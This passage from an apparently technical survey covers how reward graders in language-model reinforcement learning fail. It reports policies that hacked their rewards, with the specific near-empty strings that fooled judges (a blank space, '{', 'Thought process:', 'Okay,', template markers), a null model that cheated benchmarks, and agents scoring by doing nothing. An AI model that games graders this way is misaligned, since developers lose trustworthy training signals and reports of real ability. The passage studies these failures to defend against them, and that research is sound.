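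When the grader cannot read a response, the training code can assign it zero, assign some other default score, skip it or ask the grader again. Suppose a policy writes four responses: one right, two wrong and one unreadable. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The table shows the GRPO advantages under three of these rules.

| Response | Unreadable scores 0 | Unreadable scores 0.5 | Unreadable is skipped |
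|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right | +1.50 | +1.31 | +1.15 |
| 2 wrong | −0.50 | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| 1 unreadable | −0.50 | +0.26 | 0 |

If unreadable responses score zero, the policy gains nothing by producing them. A right answer in an unusual format becomes a false negative, though the policy can usually learn the accepted format, as it did in the arithmetic experiments. However, zero is only safe if wrong answers also get zero. In *DAPO* they get −1, so a parser that returned 0 on failure would score an unreadable response higher than a wrong one.

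A grader that gives unreadable text a default score between the scores for wrong and right answers can reward the policy for writing such text. If wrong answers score 0, right answers score 1 and the default is $d$, unreadable text scores higher on average than a readable answer whenever the policy's probability $p$ of solving the problem is less than $d$. With a default of 0.5, this is true for every problem that the policy solves less than half the time.

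Skipping an unreadable response works like masking one that hit the generation limit, so unreadable responses can become more common on hard problems. Skipping can also remove a whole type of problem from training, because if the software can't parse the reference answer, it will fail on every response to that problem.

Asking again doesn't help with a rule-based verifier, which fails the same way each time, but a judge that samples its words may write a readable verdict on the next attempt. Suppose that on each attempt the judge clearly accepts a response with probability $a$ and clearly rejects it with probability $b$. If failures score zero, the expected reward is $a$. If the software keeps asking until it gets a readable verdict, the expected reward is

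$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If a response confuses the judge so much that $a$ and $b$ are both 0.1, retrying raises the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.5. A policy could exploit this by writing text that the judge rarely rejects clearly. These are calculations, and no published experiment seems to have compared the four rules in training.

### Recall falls as policies improve

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind Long-form RewardBench) measured the precision and recall of three rule-based verifiers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. The researchers took 1,000 problems from each of four math training sets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label the answers. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with two human annotators' labels.

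Precision was about 99% or higher in every case, so an answer the rules accepted was almost certainly right. The table gives the recall on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Verifier | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

The paper gives an average recall of 86% for rule-based verifiers, meaning they rejected 14% of correct answers. The 86% figure matches the average for verl's verifier, which mostly compares strings. The other two verifiers can parse LaTeX and averaged 92% and 93%. All three did far worse on a dataset of general science questions, where recall ranged from 35% to 58%.

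Recall also fell as the models writing the answers became stronger. The Hugging Face verifier's recall averaged 92% on answers from two DeepSeek reasoning models and was higher on answers from weaker Qwen models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models solve, because the answers to those problems are harder to match. In one example, the reference answer was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four items from $n$, and the model wrote the equivalent fraction $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. The two groups of models were also trained differently, so writing style may explain part of the gap. Either way, a verifier that works well at the start of a training run may reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

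### A more accurate judge that the policy fooled

To recover the missed answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier. The rules check each answer first, and a judge rechecks only those that the rules reject. An answer therefore earns the reward if either of them accepts it:

$$r_{\text{hybrid}} = \max(r_{\text{rules}},\, r_{\text{judge}})$$

Qwen2.5-7B, trained on DeepscaleR with an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge, averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone. Training with the judge took 25.7% longer.

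The researchers then tried to improve the judge by having it write several assessments of each answer, keeping those that agreed with GPT-4o's verdict, and fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of them. On answers that the rules had rejected, the judge's recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

They also had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, and used these grades as an oracle reward. The training reward and the oracle reward stayed close until about step 450. Then the training reward jumped and the two diverged, with the oracle reward later falling steeply. Benchmark accuracy also collapsed.

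The policy had learned to answer with either a single symbol, such as `{`, or a long stretch of meaningless text. The rules rejected both, but the hybrid design then passed them to the judge, whose approval was enough for full reward. The judge's higher average accuracy on ordinary answers did not help, because the policy had stopped writing them.

Someone watching only the training reward would have seen an improvement. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available from a training run is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. Finding them also requires another source of information about correctness, such as an audit.

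The same judge failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the rewards diverged around step 400, and the policy's best benchmark average was 55.5%, below the 58.7% it reached with rules alone. On the science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps. The resulting policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% after training with rules alone.

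xVerify-3B-Ia, a classifier-style verifier that gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first, held up better. When it replaced the judge in the hybrid, the gap between the training reward and the oracle reward never exceeded 0.004. The policy's score on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7% by step 550, compared with a best of 17.8% with the fine-tuned judge and 15.3% with rules alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge's written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate, and that training on a simple right-or-wrong decision teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

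This explanation is plausible but rests on little evidence. The classifier-style result comes from one run, and xVerify-3B-Ia is also twice the size of the judge that failed and was trained on different data. Another fine-tuned judge, general-verifier, writes out its reasoning but still produced a better policy on Skywork-OR1 than rules alone did (60.6% compared with 58.7%). The policy also did not exploit the original judge before it was fine-tuned, although simple attack strings often fooled that version. Huang and colleagues think the policy may have been too weak to discover those strings.

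A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test also predicts little about how much it helps in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

### An agent that answered in code

A judge built on a much larger model failed in a similar way when researchers at Meta trained an agent to use simulated phone apps, such as email and a calendar. *ARE* (2025), a report on the software platform, describes the episode, as does *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the benchmark built with that platform.

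The verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference action. Some details must match exactly, such as which email the agent replies to. A language-model judge decides whether the agent's free text is equivalent to the reference. In search tasks, the only such action the agent has to take is sending the user the answer, so its reward depends heavily on how the judge interprets that one message.

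During training, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into that message, until the judge accepted it. In the published example, the user wanted to know which contact appeared most often in the calendar. The agent introduced the result but then wrote a long chain of nested template commands for counting events instead of naming a contact.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding a "style" check that is the same for every task, and they saw no further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. The check probably works because even a judge that can't parse the template code can detect that a message full of it is not a normal reply. Neither paper gives reward curves for the episode, so it is unclear how quickly the exploit spread or how much it lowered the agent's real success rate.

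The published verifier, which includes checks against hacking, agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts and had a precision of 99%. A judge that received all the actions and criteria in a single prompt had a precision of 53%. The attempts came from various models working through the benchmark, so the test measures the verifier's accuracy on ordinary behaviour rather than its resistance to a policy being trained against it.

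### Reworded responses and reward models

Changes of format can also affect reward models, even though they don't extract an answer. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to the prompts and responses in RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks, and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. Each change should preserve the meaning or at least the ranking. For example, typos may make a response worse, but if both responses have them, the better one should still score higher.

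All ten reward models and judges in the test lost accuracy, and on some changes they did worse than chance. The classifier that had scored highest on the original text lost its lead on 18 of the 28 changes. Some changes were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one. But natural changes also caused large drops.

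The mathematics problems in RewardBench can hide this weakness because the correct solution always gives its answer in a `\boxed{}` command, and the incorrect one always gives it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. The reward model had apparently relied partly on the box. In training, a policy could raise its reward from such a model by boxing its answers, whether or not they were right.

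As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. For a response $y$ with a human score $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, they minimised the average of

$$\big(R(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha \big(R(x, y) - R(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$. If a response with a human score of 4 gets 4 from the model but its paraphrase gets 3, the first term is 0 and the second adds a penalty of 10. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly before and after the changes.

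| Category | Ordinary training, original text | Ordinary training, changed text | With the remedy, original text | With the remedy, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The remedy made the drop in accuracy smaller in every category and roughly halved it in both kinds of chat. Part of this improvement is due to the remedy also lowering accuracy on the original text. On changed text, accuracy rose in three categories and fell in safety, which the training data did not specifically cover. The model learned only from paraphrases, but most of the benefit was on other kinds of change. For difficult chat, the drop on paraphrases only shrank from 6.6 points to 6.4.

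Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They had a language model list the qualities that should determine a score, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and rewrite responses to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model learned to prefer the better version. They also paired two existing responses with an unrelated question and labelled them tied, since neither answers it. This teaches the reward model to ignore differences in style and length that have nothing to do with the question.

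With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome improved accuracy on reWordBench by up to 9.1% and beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy was 19.78% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, compared with 21.54% lower for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial training pairs. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, because Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct the original benchmark, which was unreleased.

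Wu and colleagues also tested whether their reward model leads to better responses. They had a language model write 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. They also fine-tuned the language model on responses chosen this way. A judge preferred the results to those obtained with an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. Crome chose better responses than its competitors in similar tests. Neither team used reinforcement learning.

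## Near-empty responses that judges accept

Several widely used judges often accept a blank space, a colon or a two-word heading as a response, although these should be the easiest responses to reject because they contain no answer to compare with the reference. The fine-tuned verifier that gave full reward for a single `{` is one example, and similar weaknesses in other judges have appeared during policy training.

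### From two scores to one reward

Many judges that check answers reply only "Yes" or "No". Like any language model, such a judge gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. Only two of these scores matter, both at the first position of the judge's output. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write the difference between them as

$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}}$$

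If $F$ is positive, the judge answers "No" and the reward is 0. If $F$ is negative, the judge answers "Yes" and the reward is 1.

Suppose a judge scores "No" at 14.2 and "Yes" at 13.9 for a wrong response. $F$ is 0.3, so the reward is 0. For a second wrong response, the scores are 14.0 and 14.1, so $F$ is −0.1 and the reward is 1. If "No" and "Yes" are the only options, the probability of "No" falls only from 57% to 48%, but the reward rises from zero to full.

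Both scores come from one internal vector $h$, which summarises everything the judge has processed so far:

$$F = (w_{\text{No}} - w_{\text{Yes}}) \cdot h + b$$

Here $w_{\text{No}}$ and $w_{\text{Yes}}$ are fixed vectors for the two words, and $b$ is a constant. Any text that moves $h$ far enough in one direction will flip the verdict, even if the text is unrelated to the answer. A judge that outputs its verdict immediately also can't work through the comparison first.

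### A policy that wrote "Thought Process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this problem when a training run failed, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judging each response against a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, the trained model wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time and only "Let's solve this problem step by step." another 3%. The judge marked about 90% of the model's responses correct.

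Nobody planted this exploit. The policy probably found it easily because language models often begin a worked solution with such words, so it only had to stop early. A penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight of 0.01, did not prevent the collapse.

### Ten strings that contain no answer

Zhao and colleagues then tested judges on ten fixed responses. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from two general test sets and three mathematical ones: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH and AIME.

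None of the strings answers anything, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives the average rate over all strings and test sets, and the highest rate for any single pairing of string and test set.

| Judge | Average | Highest | Where the highest rate occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME |
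| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", general questions |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |

A judge's highest acceptance rate for any near-empty response matters more for training than its average, because one working string is enough for a policy to exploit. General-Verifier accepted a comma on at most 1.6% of any test set, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems.

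A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether it will accept near-empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human annotators almost as closely as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.88 compared with 0.90. The prompt told the general-purpose judges to answer "No" if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

Blocking the ten strings would not solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of sentences for similar phrases and found that "Let's do this step by step." fooled GPT-4o on 50.0% of GSM8K questions, nearly as often as the original phrase.

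In the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 32 or 72 billion parameters gave more false positives than those with 7 or 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response. When the researchers left the question out of the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0 on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH.

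That can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA3-8B accepted a blank space on 92% of AIME problems, and a model of its size and age could solve few of them. Leaving out the question helped much less on NaturalReasoning, one of the general test sets, where the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. And some comparisons need the question, such as whether 45° matches a reference of π/4.

### Step-by-step judging and voting

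Zhao and colleagues also had four judges reason before giving a verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts on each response. The table shows the average false-positive rates for the ten strings.

| Judge | All test sets, direct verdict | All test sets, reasoning and voting | GSM8K, direct verdict | GSM8K, reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 40.4% | 12.8% | 87.6% |
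| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 50.9% | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 41.5% | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 69.4% | 83.4% | 96.7% |

Three of the four judges improved overall, but the fourth, which had been the most robust, got much worse, and none became safe. The increases on GSM8K fit the idea that judges solve the problem themselves, since school arithmetic is easy and reasoning lets them work out the answer.

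Majority voting corrects occasional mistakes but reinforces frequent ones. If a judge accepts an empty response 20% of the time and the five verdicts are independent, the majority accepts it about 6% of the time. If the rate is 80%, the majority accepts it about 94% of the time. The experiment always combined reasoning with voting, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Training on first sentences

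As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues trained judges to reject responses that contain only the opening of a solution. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it "No". A typical first sentence is a statement that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average of some donations. They added these examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded responses and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined data. They called the new judges Master-RM.

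| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B, the 160,000 examples only) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Most of the drop in the average came from the original 160,000 examples, which earlier researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM. Adding the first sentences mainly reduced the remaining failures, such as the 10.9% rate for "Thought process:" on NaturalReasoning. None of the ten test strings appeared among the added examples, so the judge had learned to reject more than the specific strings in them.

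The extra examples did not make the judge too strict. Master-RM-7B's agreement with human annotators was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, and it scored slightly higher on a difficult benchmark for answer checkers. These tests all used fixed responses, though, and a policy in training could search for strings the tests did not include.

### Three tests of AdvJudge-Zero

The AdvJudge-Zero software searches for short strings that change a judge's verdict from "No" to "Yes". It considers only text to which a language model assigns a reasonably high probability, so its strings are closer to what a policy might write than the long gibberish that other researchers found by remapping tokens. Li and colleagues tested the weakness in three ways, and the results suggest very different levels of risk.

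In the first test, a string replaced the entire response. The researchers tested six general-purpose judges on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 pairings, the strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of the prompts, counting a prompt if any string in a large pool worked on it. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, a pool of 936 strings reached 99.85%, while the most effective single string reached only 32.7%, the rate a policy would achieve by writing that string every time.

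In the second test, the string came after a wrong solution, which was usually a short phrase stating a wrong answer. At least one string fooled Omni-Judge on 58.1% of prompts and Llama-3.2-3B on 27.5%, but the Qwen and Gemma judges were fooled on at most 23%. Without a string, the judges accepted no more than 2% of the wrong solutions. Qwen3-30B was fooled on all or nearly all prompts in the first test but on only 23% in this one, so it was much harder to fool when the response contained an answer to compare.

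The third test was ordinary GRPO training, with no strings supplied to the policy. In each MATH run, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote 8,000 responses, and Qwen3-30B judged them. Li and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses. Five of 10 runs collapsed on MATH and three of 10 on GSM8K.

They then hardened the judge by fine-tuning it to answer "Yes" to correct answers and "No" to wrong answers and the discovered strings. No run collapsed with the hardened judge on either dataset. On MATH, the median number of wrongly accepted responses fell from 168 to 40.

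Empty responses made up 88% of the 13,190 false positives in the 20 runs with the original judge, although one GSM8K run produced 5,629 of the total. With the hardened judge, accepted empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74.

In one MATH run, the policy wrote coherent solutions for 150 steps, then shortened them and was writing empty text by about step 170. At 16 responses per step, the rest of the run produced more than 5,000 responses, but the judge accepted only 200 empty or nearly empty ones in the whole run, so it seems to have rejected most of them. The policy still could not recover, because this judge gives identical rewards to a group of identical empty responses, which produces no update. Two of the 10 MATH runs with the hardened judge also ended in very short responses, so hardening did not eliminate the risk.

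The replacement test did not predict which judge would fail in training. Omni-Judge accepted replacement strings on more than 96% of prompts in three of the four datasets, but the policy never wrote those strings and training did not collapse. General-Verifier accepted the strings on less than 4% of prompts, yet all five training runs with it collapsed, and it wrongly accepted about half of the responses. When a response was cut off before its answer, General-Verifier generated an answer that the response did not contain in its own reasoning, then accepted it.

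The two papers also disagree about how well General-Verifier resists fixed strings. Li and colleagues found that Zhao and colleagues' ten strings almost never worked on it, whereas Zhao and colleagues reported success rates of up to 87%. Differences in the prompt or in how the software reads the verdict may explain the gap.

A larger policy exploited the weakness less. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the original Qwen3-30B judge wrongly accepted between 96 and 191 responses per run. That policy could solve more of the problems, so exploiting the judge could add less to its reward.

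### Template artefacts and ordinary text

Some of the discovered strings imitate parts of a chat template, such as the markers that open a new speaker's turn. If a response contains such a marker, the judge may not treat the text after it as part of the answer to be graded. Other strings contain only ordinary words.

To test how much of the weakness came from template artefacts, Li and colleagues took strings found on other model families and discarded any that contained a special marker, a speaker role, an answer heading or a verdict word. For Omni-Judge, the replacement rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, so nearly all of its weakness to these strings came from template artefacts. For Qwen3-30B, it fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. The single word "Okay," got a false positive from this judge on 85% of MATH prompts.

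This filter removed strings from the test rather than from a judge's input, and it would be too strict for real use because valid solutions contain words such as "answer" and "yes". Li and colleagues also tested a realistic form of cleaning on Qwen3-30B, stripping special tokens and tidying the spaces, and the rate went from 96% to 97%. Judging from the filter's results, cleaning should help Omni-Judge much more.

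Hardening also worked differently on the two judges. Fine-tuning on discovered strings cut Qwen3-30B's rate on strings from other model families from 98.3% to 0.4%. Omni-Judge's rate stayed at about 32%, then fell to 10.0% after the researchers balanced nine kinds of string in its training data. A later search found 3,954 new strings. On 10.3% of prompts, at least one of them still worked against the hardened Qwen3-30B.

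### Which string a policy finds first

A judge may accept many near-empty responses that a given policy never writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict the first exploit before training. If a policy writes $N$ responses per step, uses a pattern with probability $p$, and the judge accepts it with probability $a$, the expected number of rewards for that pattern per step is

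$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

A pattern's exposure is the average number of times per step that the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 63% of the time has an exposure of 6.5. If the policy writes a pattern 1.2% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, its exposure is 2.8. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

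The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such text on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of 14 known patterns, and in three runs without planted examples of these patterns, the policy did not exploit the judge in 300 steps. The researchers therefore planted examples by fine-tuning the policy on them before reinforcement learning. In the main experiment, the policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

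All 12 runs used hard problems. In a GRPO group of eight in which a share $q$ of the responses is accepted, each accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Suppose the judge gives each of eight responses to a problem a reward of 0 or 1, and training computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. An accepted response then has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one accepted and 0.54 if six are accepted. On a hard problem, a response of just `{` may be the only one the judge accepts, so the update reinforces it much more than it would on an easy problem.

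### Judges released in 2026

Newer judges reject most of the known strings. Lyu and colleagues tested two open models released in 2026 on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially only `{`. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4% and none of the other strings. The older Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" on 87.8% of MATH problems in tests by Zhao and colleagues, who used a different prompt.

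The improvement may not extend to other strings. Researchers had published the test patterns before the two models came out, so the developers could have trained against them. One accepted string is also enough for exploitation if the policy writes it often. When `{` made up only 0.3% of the examples used to prepare the policy, training against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced no exploitation, as Lyu and colleagues had predicted. The study did not include the leading closed models.

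### One response for every question

Judges that score open-ended writing can also reward responses that don't answer the instruction. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model", which gives the same response to every instruction. It achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

The researchers wrote these responses deliberately to manipulate the judge, rather than collecting short text that a policy had produced by chance. They had no access to the benchmarks' instructions, yet their prewritten responses could beat real answers.

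### Agents that do nothing

Programs that grade agents can also reward them for doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket whose terms forbid it. A good agent checks the rules and refuses, which leaves the booking database unchanged, just as doing nothing would. In the notation for blind spots, $T$ reduces both attempts to the same final state, so the grader can't distinguish them.

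Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found a different cause in their ComtradeBench, which tests agents on collecting and cleaning trade records. An empty data file with a well-formed description and a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct records, because the scoring program only compared the number of records with the number the agent reported and never checked the records themselves.

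Two other agent benchmarks, AppWorld and WorkArena, reliably catch missing work. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct runs so that the agent left out work, entered a wrong value, or claimed success without doing anything. AppWorld rejected all 168 edited runs. WorkArena rejected 84 of 93, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value. Abrich included only tasks that require a change to stored data, which excludes tasks like τ-bench's impossible ones, where doing nothing is correct.

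Both benchmarks were weaker at detecting extra actions. AppWorld passed six runs in which a repeated action created an extra record, such as a duplicate payment request. When WorkArena checked only once after the agent had submitted the form, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent filled in a field it hadn't been asked to fill in.

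## Finding and closing blind spots

Many blind spots come from software settings, so a few hundred test responses can expose them before training starts. Others appear only when the policy's outputs change, so a training team has to look for those during the run.

### Comparing the two texts

The most direct check is to save what the policy wrote and what the grader received, then compare them. The team recovers the grader's version by decoding the tokens that enter the model after the template and any truncation have been applied. The comparison can show a missing ending, a lost prompt, a dropped marker or text scrambled by the wrong tokenizer. It would have revealed that the reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment never received the story. It doesn't show whether the grader judges the text it receives well.

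To find out how often inputs exceed the grader's limit, the team counts the tokens in each prompt and response with the grader's own tokenizer, adds those in the template, and compares the total with the limit. It also needs separate counts by language and task, because an overall average can hide a group whose inputs the software nearly always truncates. Training may make responses longer, so it helps to repeat the comparison with every length increased by half.

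A judge can misjudge text that fits within its input limit, and measuring the text's length won't show where this begins. Chen and colleagues divided each of six datasets into quarters by output length and tested four strong judges. On three datasets, accuracy generally fell as outputs grew longer. On another, it peaked in the second quarter, and on a set of writing preferences, some judges did better on longer outputs.

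### Probes with known answers

A team can test the scoring itself by planting an error and checking whether the score falls. Huang and colleagues did this at different positions in long responses, but left out mathematics because a false step would disrupt the reasoning after it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) handles mathematics with small edits to correct solutions. It uses 720 solutions, each in one clean version and four with different errors, for a total of 3,600. One edit changes a number between 40% and 70% of the way through and leaves the final answer correct, so a judge can't find the error by checking only the first or last step. Another changes only the final answer. A judge that catches the wrong answer but misses the altered number is probably checking little besides the answer.

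The same method works for agents. Froger and colleagues altered the reference actions for their phone-app tasks in ways they knew would keep the attempt valid or make it invalid, then tested whether the verifier classified each attempt correctly.

Evaluations of a grader should report results by type of error. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in recorded runs of medical agents. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A rule-based checker caught 71% of all faults, a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%, and the two combined caught 97%. The checker also found skipped checks in nine of the 587 unedited runs that the benchmark had accepted. In those nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the result that justified that decision.

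Other useful probes include empty responses, single symbols, stock openings, shuffled words and answers to a different prompt, but passing a short list of tests proves little. Even if a judge rejects a string on all 300 test prompts, it could still accept that string about 1% of the time.

A team can also sample the untrained policy to see which errors it already makes. Gupta and Joshi report that 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict where the leaky tests in Zhang's study would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. To screen judges before training, Lyu and colleagues suggest combining how often the policy writes a pattern with how often the judge accepts it. All their experiments, including the training runs, took about 242 GPU hours.

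### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A team plans to train a policy to write reports in English and Greek. The reward model accepts at most 4,096 tokens, and the software cuts any excess from the end. The team samples 800 English and 200 Greek reports from the untrained policy and builds 200 pairs for each position where it plants an error.

| Check | Invented result |
|---|---|
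| Prompt and report exceed the input limit | 24 English (3%), 70 Greek (35%) |
| Same check with reports 50% longer | 25% English, 81% Greek |
| Sound report preferred, error near the start | 88% |
| Sound report preferred, error in the middle | 71% |
| Sound report preferred, error near the end | 84% |
| Empty report scores above a real one | 0 of 300 prompts |
| Report on another topic scores above a real one | 27 of 300 prompts (9%) |
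| Received text differs for reasons other than length | 4 of 1,000 reports |

The software truncates 9.4% of all reports, but more than a third of the Greek ones. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens would fix most of this, but it would not improve the weaker results on errors planted in the middle of reports, because those pairs already fit within 4,096 tokens. With 200 pairs, the 71% result has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the gap from 88% is unlikely to be due to chance.

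The 9% for off-topic reports suggests that the reward model sometimes scores style regardless of the prompt. The four unexplained differences are also worth investigating. If the policy wrote a chat-template marker and the software dropped everything after it, training could make this rare accident common.

### Signals during a run

The simplest signals are the shares of responses that hit the generation limit, exceed the grader's input limit, lack a readable answer or verdict, or are in the wrong language. Each share is more informative alongside the average reward for those responses. If truncated responses start to receive higher rewards than complete ones, training encourages the policy to produce more of them.

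These signals miss exploits that are short, readable and in the right language. A policy that writes only "Thought Process:" triggers none of them, although a plot of response length would show the collapse. A policy can also learn to fool the language detector.

Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit, which applies even to a monitor with access to every prompt, response and verifier label, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of answer, and either both kinds are correct or only the first is. If everything else is the same, training produces identical records in both cases, so no calculation on those records can determine which case holds.

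### A grader outside the training loop

A second grader that isn't used to compute the reward can supply the outside information such a monitor lacks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared two training graders with a reference panel of judges. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score kept improving until the end of the run.

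Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of verifiers for robots, propose using a held-out panel at every checkpoint. The panel rescores the attempts that the training verifier accepted, and the team reports the share it rejects. They also propose a measure of how much of the reward gain is real:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is the rise in the training grader's score between the first and last checkpoints, and $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ is the rise in the panel's score. If the training score goes from 0.60 to 0.80 and the panel's from 0.55 to 0.60, the ratio $\Delta_{\text{panel}}/\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is 0.25, meaning the panel's score rose a quarter as much as the training score. The two scores must be on comparable scales, and the ratio becomes unstable when the training gain is small. Nobody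 has yet run this test on a learned verifier for robots.

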